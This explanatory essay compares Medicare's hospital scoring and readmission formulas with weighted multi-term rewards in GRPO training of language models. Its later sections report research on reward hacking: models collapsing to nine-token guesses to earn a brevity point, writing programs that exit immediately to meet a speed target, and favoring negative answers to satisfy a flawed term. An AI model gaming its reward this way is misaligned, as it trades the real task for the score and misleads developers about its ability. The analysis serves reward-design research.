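In 2016, if a hospital had scores only for clinical processes (weighted 10 percent) and spending (weighted 25 percent), spending made up 25/35, or 71 percent, of its total score. GAO found that at hospitals with missing scores, spending could count for 25 to 50 percent of the total in 2015, when its official weight was 20 percent, and for 26 to 71 percent in the next two years.

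Hospital C, another of GAO's examples from 2017, had no score for outcomes or safety. Its spending score was a perfect 100 and had a 45 percent weight in its total. Although it scored only 60 for clinical processes and 32 for patient experience, its total was 65.5, about 20 points above Hospital A's.

In 2017, 68 percent of hospitals with missing scores received bonuses, compared with 50 percent of those with complete scores. The reweighting may not explain the whole difference, because small hospitals also tended to do better on spending and patient experience.

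GAO's method of identifying lower-quality hospitals also exaggerates the problem here. It compared each hospital's total weighted quality points with the median, 29.03, but fewer quality points are available when spending counts for more. Hospital C earned 20 of a possible 54.5 points, or 37 percent, while the median is 39 percent of the 75 points available to a hospital with complete scores. So Hospital C was only slightly below the median on the domains that CMS scored. Of the 345 lower-quality hospitals with bonuses in 2017, 182 lacked at least one quality score, and some of them may not belong in the count.

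### The threshold that Medicare didn't adopt

Das and colleagues proposed that hospitals below a minimum quality threshold receive no bonus, however little their patients cost. Das called this "a fairly easy fix", and some other Medicare programs already had such a rule. In 2016 CMS said it would consider denying bonuses to hospitals whose quality was below the national median.

It never did. In 2017, GAO recommended that CMS prevent spending from disproportionately affecting the total score, and HHS replied that the law doesn't allow a minimum total score for bonuses. A minimum for quality alone would be a different rule, but GAO understood the law to prohibit minimum performance standards more generally.

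In 2019, according to GAO, CMS instead proposed changing the weights by removing the safety domain and giving more weight to clinical care. It dropped the plan after its own analysis confirmed rural and small hospitals' concerns that they would lose from the change. CMS later revised the spending measure, for use in HVBP after a year of public reporting. GAO expected this to improve the balance, but a good score on the revised measure can still compensate for poor quality.

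CMS also kept its method of redistributing missing weights. GAO credited it with other steps that reduce the effect:

- **More domains required.** Hospitals now need scores in at least three domains instead of two. But this rule already applied in 2017, when GAO counted 345 lower-quality hospitals with bonuses.
- **A sepsis measure.** CMS added it to the safety domain, which may allow more hospitals to receive a safety score.
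- **Extra points.** Hospitals could earn up to ten points for good performance combined with a large share of patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. CMS removed this adjustment beginning with fiscal year 2026, as MHA's *CMS releases FY 2026 hospital inpatient prospective payment system final rule* reports.

GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented. Spending still makes up a quarter of the score.

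### Dilution in GRPO

Medicare's weights have to sum to 100 percent, so a new weight reduces the share left for the old ones. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect. If a reward contains only correctness, worth one point, and half of the answers are right, then right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong answers get −1, a gap of 2.0.

Adding a format term that is also worth one point, has 50 percent success and is independent of correctness doubles the reward variance from 0.25 to 0.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.71. A right answer and a wrong one that do equally well on format still differ by one point in reward, but the gap between their advantages falls 29 percent, from 2 to 1.41 (1/0.71), even though the weight on correctness is the same.

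With $n$ independent terms of this kind, the gap is $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.15 with three terms and 1.0 with four. But a new term that hardly varies reduces the gap only slightly. If 95 percent of responses already have the right format, the gap is 1.83. If format is worth only 0.1 points, with success at 50 percent, the gap is 1.99.

The old term loses more when the new one conflicts with it. Suppose the new term rewards brevity, and 30 percent of right answers are brief compared with 70 percent of wrong ones. Right answers then score only 0.6 points higher on average than wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an average gap of 1.10, compared with 1.41 when the terms are independent.

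Per-term normalization doesn't always prevent dilution. MO-GRPO doesn't divide again after adding the terms, so correctness keeps its gap of 2.0. GDPO rescales the sum, which brings the gap back to about 1.41 in this example. That may partly explain why formatting declined in the tool-calling experiment.

### How a right answer can lose to a wrong one

When a high score on one term compensates for a low score on another, it can change the direction of training as well as its strength. Suppose a reward gives one point each for correctness, brevity and format, and four responses have totals of 2, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO therefore gives the last response an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58.

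These totals could come from three short, well-formatted wrong answers and one long, untidy right answer. With correctness alone, the right answer would have had an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The two added terms reverse every sign, so training makes the only right answer less likely.

Four right answers could also produce the same totals if none is brief and only the last is badly formatted. The last answer's advantage is again −1.73, but here training favors better-formatted right answers, as the designer wanted. GRPO computes advantages from the totals alone, so it treats the two groups identically.

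Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, proved that right answers can receive negative advantages. In their setup, a right answer earns $\alpha$ points, and the auxiliary terms together add between 0 and 1. Let $\bar r_1$ be the average auxiliary score of the right answers in a group and $\bar r_0$ that of the wrong ones. If the right answers' average total is below the group's average, at least one of them must have a negative advantage. This condition simplifies to

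$$\alpha < \bar r_0 - \bar r_1$$

So it holds when the wrong answers' lead on the auxiliary terms adds more to the reward than correctness does, which can't happen if $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

The paper also presents the condition as necessary, but that half of the proof fails. Suppose three right answers have totals of 2, 2 and 1, and a wrong one has 0. The right answers average 1.67, above the group's average of 1.25, but the one with a total of 1 still gets a negative advantage. This can happen even with a large $\alpha$. Suppose correctness is worth 10 points, and 14 of 16 answers are right and earn the full auxiliary score of 1. Another right answer earns no auxiliary points, and the last answer is wrong and scores zero. The average is 10.25, so the right answer with 10 points is below it. A large $\alpha$ does prevent the more harmful case, in which a wrong answer outranks a right one.

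Yan and colleagues tested the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. A correct proof received +1 and an incorrect one −1. Two more terms, for length and repetition, had the same weight and also ranged from −1 to +1. An incorrect proof that was short and not repetitive could therefore total nearly +1, while a correct proof that was long and repetitive could total nearly −1.

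| Training | MiniF2F pass rate | MathOlympiadBench problems solved (of 360) | PutnamBench problems solved (of 644) | Average tokens on MathOlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 28,693 |
| GRPO, all three terms | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 14,906 |
| Equal-right advantage, all three terms | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 15,632 |

With GRPO, the added terms cut output length on MathOlympiadBench by almost half, and the model produced slightly fewer correct proofs on each benchmark. The results are averages of ten runs, but the losses are small, and the experiment can't distinguish dilution from compensation.

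The paper's remedy is the equal-right advantage in the last row. For problems with a pass rate at or below a set threshold, correctness determines the sign of the advantage and the auxiliary terms determine only its size, so a correct proof never gets a negative advantage. Above the threshold, the auxiliary scores alone determine the advantage. The model in the last row also trained on a larger share of difficult problems (30 percent instead of 20), so its lead over GRPO may not come entirely from the new formula.

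### What changes without normalization

If training subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a right answer keeps its one-point lead over a wrong one however many terms the reward has. The new term adds its own signal. With two independent terms at 50 percent success, the typical size of an advantage rises from 0.5 to 0.71, so the total training signal is about 41 percent stronger.

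A KL penalty makes the consequence easy to calculate. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the model that best balances reward against penalty gives each response $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is right half the time. With correctness as the only term, the share of right answers rises to 73 percent. Adding an independent format term leaves it at 73 percent, but the KL distance from the starting model doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22. The extra distance matters because the model may also change in ways that no term measures.

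A designer could strengthen the penalty to bring the distance back to 0.11, but the share of right answers would then fall to about two-thirds. The new term would again dilute the old ones because the designer would have fixed the total again, this time by limiting how far the model may move.

Compensation happens with or without normalization. In the group with totals of 2, 2, 2 and 1, the last response still gets −0.75 without the division, even if it is the only right answer. Similarly, Medicare could have offset dilution by adding money to the pool, but Hospital B's low spending would still have made up for its poor survival rates.

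## Did hospitals change their care when the formula changed?

When Medicare added spending to the hospital score, bonuses immediately shifted to different hospitals. The new formula would have caused that shift even if every doctor and nurse had kept working exactly as before. If the formula also changed how hospitals treat patients, their history is evidence about behavior as well as scores.

### HVBP's effect on quality

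In a 2015 audit, GAO compared trends before and after HVBP began in October 2012 and found no visible shift on any of the program measures it examined. Clinical process measures made up 70 percent of the first year's score, but the median hospital was already at or close to 100 percent on all of them, so there was little room to improve on most of the score. Patient experience had more room to improve, but it rose as steadily before the program as after it. Ryan, Burgess and colleagues (2015), in *The early effects of Medicare's mandatory hospital pay-for-performance program*, also found no improvement linked to the timing of the incentives. Some process scores had risen shortly before the program started, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because hospitals were preparing for it.

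A later evaluation covered the first four years. Its comparison group was critical access hospitals, small and mostly rural hospitals that HVBP doesn't cover, and the researchers matched the two groups on their earlier performance. The table shows how much more the HVBP hospitals changed than the others:

| Outcome | Difference in change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical processes | +0.08 standard deviations | −0.14 to +0.30 |
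| Patient experience | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.31 to +0.12 |
| Heart attack deaths | −0.28 percentage points | −1.72 to +1.15 |
| Heart failure deaths | −0.21 percentage points | −0.53 to +0.11 |
| Pneumonia deaths | −0.43 percentage points | −0.71 to −0.15 |

Only the fall in pneumonia deaths was statistically significant. The heart attack result is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, and the smallest comparison group had just 31 hospitals.

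Critical access hospitals may also differ from larger ones in ways that matching can't remove. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, avoided that problem by comparing 1,902 hospitals that were all in the program. Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61 percent of patient days in one group and 41 percent in the other, so the first group had a larger incentive to improve. Death rates changed almost equally in both groups. The differences were slightly unfavorable to the group with the larger incentive, at 0.03 percentage points for heart attack, 0.04 for heart failure and 0.11 for pneumonia, but none was statistically significant. This casts some doubt on the pneumonia benefit, although the study compared a larger incentive with a smaller one rather than with no incentive.

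More time under the incentives doesn't seem to have helped either. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* (Liu, Nai and Yang, 2022) describes a comparison of 214 hospitals that had been in a voluntary pilot program since 2003 with 975 similar hospitals that faced incentives only from 2013. The two groups didn't differ significantly in clinical quality or mortality.

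One possible reason is that the sums were small. In 2015 the median bonus was $39,000 and the median penalty $56,000, according to GAO. Officials at eight hospitals told the auditors that HVBP had reinforced their existing work on quality without causing major changes. They couldn't calculate their own spending scores and didn't clearly understand how to improve them. The four-year evaluation suggested that simpler criteria and larger incentives might have achieved more, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

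### What one more point is worth

The typical bonus says little about what a hospital would gain by improving one particular thing. Economists call that gain the marginal incentive. Norton, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, calculated it by following an improvement through each step of the formula:

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{payment}}{\Delta\,\text{measure}} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{points}}{\Delta\,\text{measure}} \times \frac{\Delta\,\text{total score}}{\Delta\,\text{points}} \times \frac{\Delta\,\text{bonus rate}}{\Delta\,\text{total score}} \times \frac{\Delta\,\text{payment}}{\Delta\,\text{bonus rate}}$$

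If the average total score is 40, a hospital with $50 million in base payments under the 2027 rules would gain about $10,400 from one more point out of ten for pneumonia survival, which adds 0.42 to its total score. One more point for spending adds 2.5 and is worth $62,500.

A hospital that improves its survival rate often earns no more achievement points for it. One that raises its pneumonia survival from 83 to 84 percent is still below the bottom of the achievement scale, and one that goes from 88 to 89 percent was already above the top. Points for improvement make up for only part of this.

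Norton and colleagues estimated what one additional death would have cost each hospital in Michigan. It would have cost nothing at 17 of 50 hospitals for heart attack, 33 of 73 for heart failure and 25 of 75 for pneumonia. The highest cost was $44,683, for a heart attack death at one hospital. They also calculated what hospitals nationwide would gain by moving up a tenth of the ranking on one measure. The median gain was around $20,000 for the spending measure, but less than $5,000 for measures of patient experience or clinical processes.

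A measure's effect on a hospital's score depends on the width of its scale as well as its weight, because a small change in the death rate moves a hospital a long way along a narrow scale. *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Norton, 2024) describes a calculation of how much Medicare spending a hospital would have to save to earn as many points as it would by giving patients one more year of healthy life. The average was about $1.2 million, while the threshold for judging a treatment worth its cost is usually $50,000 to $200,000. The formula therefore gave survival a very high value relative to savings, even though spending had its own domain.

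### Did hospitals improve where it paid most?

If hospitals respond to marginal incentives, each should improve most on the measures where it has the most to gain. Norton and colleagues tested this on 18 measures, using changes in scores between fiscal years 2015 and 2016. On seven measures, hospitals with more to gain improved significantly more. On two they did significantly worse, and the other nine showed no clear relationship. After the researchers accounted for each hospital's incentives on all the other measures, nine results fitted the prediction and one contradicted it.

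Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Moneyball in Medicare*, studied spending, and survival after heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, at 2,674 hospitals from 2015 to 2018. Hospitals with any incentive improved more than those with none, and survival improved more when the incentive was larger. More than 30 percent of hospitals had no incentive to improve heart attack survival. Norton, Lawton and Li therefore recommend giving more hospitals at least a small incentive.

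There is reason for caution here, because a hospital's marginal incentive depends on its last score, and a hospital that scored low by chance will tend to do better next time whatever it is paid. The researchers controlled for each hospital's starting performance, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Hospitals also learned their fiscal year 2015 results too late to act on them in most of the care that counted for 2016. CMS tells hospitals their results for a fiscal year only when that year begins, and payments in fiscal year 2016 depended mostly on care in the year that ended in September 2014. Hospitals could have guessed their incentives from the year before, since a hospital's incentives were similar from one year to the next (correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9). But the officials who spoke to GAO said they couldn't reproduce their mortality or spending scores, which are the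 measures in the follow-up.

The two kinds of study are also hard to reconcile. More than 90 percent of hospitals had some incentive to improve heart failure survival. If even a small incentive helps, hospitals in HVBP should have improved more than those outside it. The four-year evaluation found no significant difference, though its confidence interval includes a reduction in mortality of half a percentage point. Hospitals may have responded modestly to what each measure paid, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the formula changed their payments.

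### A penalty on one outcome

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which is separate from HVBP, penalizes hospitals when too many patients come back within 30 days of leaving. Congress created it in 2010, and penalties began in October 2012. The economist Atul Gupta (2020), in an appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the formula, which in simplified form is

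$$\text{penalty rate} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{k} \max(0,\; r_k - 1)\; b_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the hospital's readmissions for condition $k$ relative to the number expected for its patients, $b_k$ is what Medicare pays it for that condition, and $B$ is its total base payments. The "max" means that a hospital gets no credit for doing better than expected, so, unlike in HVBP, a good result for pneumonia can't compensate for a bad one for heart failure.

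The penalties were also larger than those under HVBP. In the first three years, between 64 and 78 percent of eligible hospitals received one, and the average penalty ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 percent of payments, according to GAO. The median HVBP penalty in 2015 was 0.26 percent.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, followed readmissions and deaths among Medicare patients aged 65 and over. These are the unadjusted rates for 2006 and 2014:

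| | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 18.9% → 16.0% | 23.0% → 21.4% | 17.4% → 16.5% |
| Died in the hospital | 10.4% → 9.7% | 4.3% → 3.5% | 5.3% → 4.0% |
| Died within 30 days of leaving | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 7.6% → 8.6% |

Readmissions, adjusted for patients' health, were nearly flat until early 2010. They then fell for all three conditions, and fell fastest between the program's announcement and its first penalties.

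Other things were changing in health care at the time, so the fall in readmissions doesn't show that the penalty caused it. Gupta estimated the penalty's effect from differences in how strongly it affected individual hospitals. In the published version of his paper, Gupta (2021) attributes two-thirds of the fall and a decrease in heart attack deaths to the penalty. Better care accounts for only about half of the hospitals' response. He also examined changes in which patients hospitals admitted, which can lower the readmission rate without making anyone healthier.

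### Did the penalty cost lives?

The rise in heart failure deaths after discharge alarmed some doctors. A hospital could avoid a readmission by caring for patients better, but also by turning away someone who needed to come back.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, by a different research team (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018), covered 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. According to the trade magazine OR Manager, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0 to 18.4 percent, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent and deaths within a year rose from 31.3 to 36.3 percent. The researchers wrote that the finding, "if confirmed", might require Medicare to reconsider the program for heart failure.

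*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays and accounted for the rise in deaths that was already under way. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the program, by another 0.49 points after the announcement, and by 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia, the three increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

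But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. This count includes deaths in the hospital, which were falling. Some patients who would once have died there may instead have died soon after leaving, which would raise deaths after discharge without raising deaths overall.

Khera and colleagues dispute the link more directly. In their data, heart failure deaths after discharge began to rise as early as 2007, three years before the program existed, and the rise didn't speed up significantly when Medicare announced the program or began to collect penalties. This doesn't rule out harm, because they estimate that the monthly increase went from 0.004 percentage points before the announcement to 0.010 after it, and the confidence interval for that change extends to 0.015. A change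 of 0.015 would add an average of about 0.22 points over the 30 months before penalties began, which is also what Wadhera and colleagues found for that period.

Later data make a lasting effect less likely. According to *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2024), the 30-day death rate after a first heart failure admission rose from 6.7 percent in 2008 to 7.4 percent in 2013, then fell to 6.9 percent by 2016 while the penalties continued. These figures aren't adjusted for how sick the patients were. Gupta's comparison between hospitals, which depends less on national trends, is also evidence against harm, at least for heart attacks. The penalty probably reduced readmissions, but it hasn't been proven to increase deaths among heart failure patients.

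### What carries over to language models

The findings about dilution, compensation and flat stretches in a scale apply to any weighted sum, whether it determines a hospital's payment or a response's advantage. If all of a model's answers to a prompt are more than twice the target length, the length rule in *Train Long, Think Short* can't favor the shorter ones, just as HVBP gave many hospitals nothing for preventing one more death. Process scores in HVBP's first year were nearly perfect, so that term was saturated despite its large nominal weight.

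The weak response to HVBP is a different matter, because most of the likely reasons for it don't apply to a model:

- **Small incentives.** A hospital can decide that $39,000 isn't worth a new program. In GRPO, even a term with a tiny nominal weight has full influence when answers differ on nothing else.
- **Professional motives.** Norton points out that the people who treat patients don't receive the bonuses, and that professional norms already push them to give good care. Those norms may also protect care that no measure covers. A model has habits from its earlier training, and a KL penalty may help to preserve them, but no professional norms stand in the way of changing them.
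- **Delay.** Hospitals wait about two years for the payment that their care earns, while training acts on a model's scores at once.

HVBP therefore doesn't show that a small extra term will leave a model's behavior unchanged. The readmission penalty is probably closer to what happens in training, because it had larger stakes and a single target, but hospitals could still choose how to respond to it.

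Noise affects hospital scores and model training differently. A few deaths can change a small hospital's score for a whole year, whereas training averages over thousands of responses, so random scoring errors partly cancel out. Errors that always favor the same kind of answer don't cancel out, so training reinforces that kind of answer.

Hospitals and language models also game their scores differently. Medicare adjusts death rates for patients' other illnesses, which it takes from the diagnosis codes on hospitals' bills. A hospital that records more diagnoses can make its patients look sicker and its results look better without treating anyone differently. A language model has no separate records to alter. When the translation model in *MO-GRPO* wrote English to score well on readability, it changed its actual behavior, and users would have received the English.

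Cause and effect are easier to establish for models than for hospitals, because a developer can train two copies of the same model, one with the new term and one without, and compare them. Nobody can rerun 2010 without the readmission penalty, which is why researchers with millions of patient records still disagree about its effects.

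## What happens when the new term is easier to satisfy than the old one?

A language model can learn to keep its answers short within about a hundred training steps, but learning to solve harder math problems takes much longer. If a reward includes terms for both brevity and correctness, the model tends to improve on brevity first. Correctness then dipped and mostly recovered in one 2026 paper, but collapsed in another.

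### Normalizing the terms before adding them

The milder result comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper that begins with a flaw in how GRPO treats a sum of terms. Suppose a reward gives one point for each of two yes-or-no terms, and the model writes two responses to a prompt. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If their totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response now satisfies both terms.

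GDPO instead normalizes each term within the group, as MO-GRPO does, before weighting and adding the terms. It then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

With totals of 0 and 2, each term contributes −1 to one response and +1 to the other. The sums are −2 and +2, twice as large as for totals of 0 and 1. The last step divides every value in the batch by the same number, so it preserves that ratio. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

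The paper also says that GDPO can find differences between responses whose totals are all equal, but its example doesn't show this. In the example, two responses satisfy only one term and a third satisfies only the other. Because each response satisfies exactly one of the two terms, the normalized scores cancel and every advantage is still zero. With three terms, the advantages can differ. Suppose four responses earn one point each, the first for term A, the second for term B and the last two for term C. The first two then get +0.15 before the batch step and the last two get −0.15.

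Per-term normalization gives more credit to whichever success is rarer in the group. Suppose one of four responses is right but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. GRPO gives each of the first three the same advantage, +0.58. Per-term normalization gives the right answer +0.73 and the short wrong ones +0.42. If two responses were right but long and only one was short but wrong, the short wrong one would get the larger advantage.

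Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, with 4,000 training examples and 100 training steps. The format term was worth 0 or 1, and the correctness term ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the reference. The results are averages of five runs:

| Model | Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
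| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Correctness could vary by six points and format by only one, so correctness usually dominated the sum, which probably explains the zero. When all the tool calls in a group score alike, GRPO's division still gives format full influence, but without the division the formatting differences stay small. GDPO puts both terms on the same scale in every group where they vary, which may explain its lead better than the number of distinct advantages does.

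### A limit of 4,000 tokens

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition math. All three could already reason well. Responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long. Each response earned one point for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

With both methods, the smallest model had a nearly perfect length score after about 100 steps, and its correctness score fell over the same period. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept rising. With GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew longer. The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, and the share of responses over the limit:

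| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% right, 91.5% too long | 23.1% right, 10.8% too long | 29.4% right, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% right, 85.6% too long | 50.2% right, 2.1% too long | 53.1% right, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% right, 71.3% too long | 54.6% right, 2.5% too long | 56.9% right, 0.1% too long |

On the easier benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 49.8 percent on Minerva to 53.2 percent with GRPO and 53.8 percent with GDPO. But Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on correctness alone. Such a model would probably have improved too, so we can't tell how much the length term lowered accuracy.

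The length reward was then given a smaller weight to try to protect correctness. On the 7B model, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 left the average share of overlong responses at 0.9 percent with GRPO and raised it only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent with GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, to 2.1 percent with GRPO and 1.6 percent with GDPO.

A rough calculation suggests why. If training simply maximized the average total reward, a long response would increase the reward only if the extra length raised the chance of a right answer by more than the length term's weight. That is impossible at a weight of 1.0. At 0.5, the chance would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points, say from 20 percent to over 70, and few problems are like that. At 0.25, it would have to rise by only 25 points, which may be realistic for some AIME problems.

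### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues next gated the length term, so that a response earned the length point only if it was also correct. Suppose that on a hard problem a short response has a 20 percent chance of being right and a long one has a 50 percent chance. With equal weights and no gate, the short response earns 1.2 points on average and the long one 0.5. With the gate, the short response earns only 0.4, so the long one scores higher. On an easy problem, where the chances are 90 and 95 percent, the short response still scores higher with the gate, averaging 1.8 points to the long one's 0.95.

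The 7B model's results, averaged over the five benchmarks, fit this reasoning. Before training, the model got 68.0 percent right, and 54.2 percent of its responses were too long.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gated | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% right, 0.9% too long | 68.3% right, 10.7% too long | 68.8% right, 0.2% too long | 70.4% right, 4.9% too long |
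| 0.75 | 67.8% right, 1.0% too long | 70.0% right, 14.6% too long | 68.7% right, 0.5% too long | 70.4% right, 12.1% too long |
| 0.5 | 68.7% right, 0.9% too long | 70.4% right, 17.1% too long | 68.6% right, 0.5% too long | 70.8% right, 12.3% too long |
| 0.25 | 68.8% right, 2.1% too long | 70.6% right, 20.2% too long | 69.3% right, 1.6% too long | 71.2% right, 13.8% too long |

Gating raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. It also gave the weight the effect a designer would expect, so each reduction let more responses run long. The paper says that GRPO's accuracy did not improve under the gate's looser length limit, but that is true only at a weight of 1.0.

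A gate doesn't always make responses longer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a gated length reward with one that also rewarded short wrong answers, and the gated version produced shorter and more accurate answers.

The gate can still go wrong if it takes points away from right answers instead of adding them. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied such a reward in *Think Dense, Not Long*. A right answer of length $L$ earned $1 - \gamma L$ and a wrong one earned zero, so longer right answers had a smaller lead over wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 1.5B model trained this way averaged 421 tokens and got 76.1 percent right. Without the penalty, and with a slightly different training method, it averaged 1,921 tokens and got 85.1 percent right.

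Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty on length is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. In their results, though, it reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell only from 25.0 to 23.3 percent. Their method compares the length of each correct answer only with those of other correct answers, and weakens the penalty when few answers in the group are correct. Across four benchmarks, this gave 68.5 percent accuracy with 4,908 tokens, versus 68.1 percent with 6,061 tokens without a penalty.

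### Adding a third term

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model to write programs. The reward began with two terms, the share of tests passed and a gated length term, and they then added a point for code that ran without errors. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| | GRPO, two terms | GRPO, three terms | GDPO, two terms | GDPO, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 60.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
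| Responses too long | 12.3% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Programs with errors | 21.0% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 12.8% |

The new term had the intended effect with both methods, but more responses broke the length limit with GRPO, and slightly fewer tests passed with GDPO. GDPO also lost its 2.5-point lead over GRPO in tests passed. These results are averages, and they varied between benchmarks. With GDPO, the share of overlong responses rose from 5.0 to 8.5 percent on one benchmark and fell from 18.4 to 13.6 percent on another. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for this experiment, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

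The new point for running without crashing conflicted little with the reward for passing tests, because a program that crashes can't pass its tests. A program that does nothing would also have earned the new point, but the model evidently didn't end up writing programs like that.

### A limit of 200 tokens

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a similar reward. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard math problems, with one point for a right answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. Responses were capped at 512 tokens. They mainly measured pass@4, the share of test problems for which at least one of four answers is right.

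| Reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Responses both right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Equal sum, normalized per term (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

An average of nine tokens leaves no room for reasoning. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the equal sum answered only "1", when the right answer is 4. These models still beat the untrained one, but its responses averaged 497 tokens, so many of them probably hit the 512-token cap before reaching an answer.

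The same thing happened with programs. When Li and colleagues added a point for running in under 60 milliseconds, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded and 0.595 with a gate. When they tried a point for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, pass@4 fell to 0.108 because the model mostly wrote programs that exited at once. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.585.

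In one run, the model earned points for correctness, brevity and a negative final answer. The last term was deliberately flawed, since only about 5 percent of the problems have negative answers. The model first learned to be brief, then to give negative answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 1.8 percent, compared with 20.7 percent when the reward was the sum of correctness and brevity, 45.2 percent with the gate, and 50.3 percent with correctness alone.

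### Why the easier term wins

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model of two competing behaviors, which we can call guessing and solving, and a third that earns nothing. Guessing always earns the brevity point, and with probability $\eta$ it also earns the correctness point. Solving earns both points with probability $\eta$. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the correctness point alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise earns nothing. So $\eta$ measures how compatible the two terms are, and $\rho$ measures how reliably solving works when the answer can't also be short.

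Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. Guessing earns 1 + 0.1, or 1.1 points on average. Solving earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.01 points. Guessing is slightly ahead, even though it gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and solving does so 91 percent of the time. In general, guessing leads by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

which is positive unless one of the two probabilities is exactly 1.

The paper proves that when the new term is easier to satisfy, GRPO moves all of the probability to guessing, whatever the model did at first. The theorem covers any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives correctness alone the same score as brevity alone. The rule must also score one satisfied term above none, and two at least as high as one.

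Guessing does have the higher average reward. An equal sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long right one, and a designer who values the two equally would have no reason to object to guessing. Li and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with what the designer actually values. If correctness is worth $w_P$ to the designer and brevity is worth $w_A$, guessing is the wrong outcome only when $\rho w_P > w_A$.

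The proof also leaves out much of what happens in real training. It uses the average update instead of random samples, and has no KL penalty. The success rates are fixed, so the model can't get better at solving or discover concise solutions. The result also covers only where training ends up, not how long it takes. In the example above, if the model starts by solving 45 percent of the time and guessing 5 percent, solving becomes more common at first, and guessing takes 10,235 updates to reach 99 percent. From another starting point, with different probabilities, it takes about a million. A real run might stop well before the collapse, so a developer can't predict from the theorem alone whether one will occur.

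In the experiments, the collapse happened within 500 steps. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent it, and with a penalty a hundred times stronger, the model learned almost nothing.

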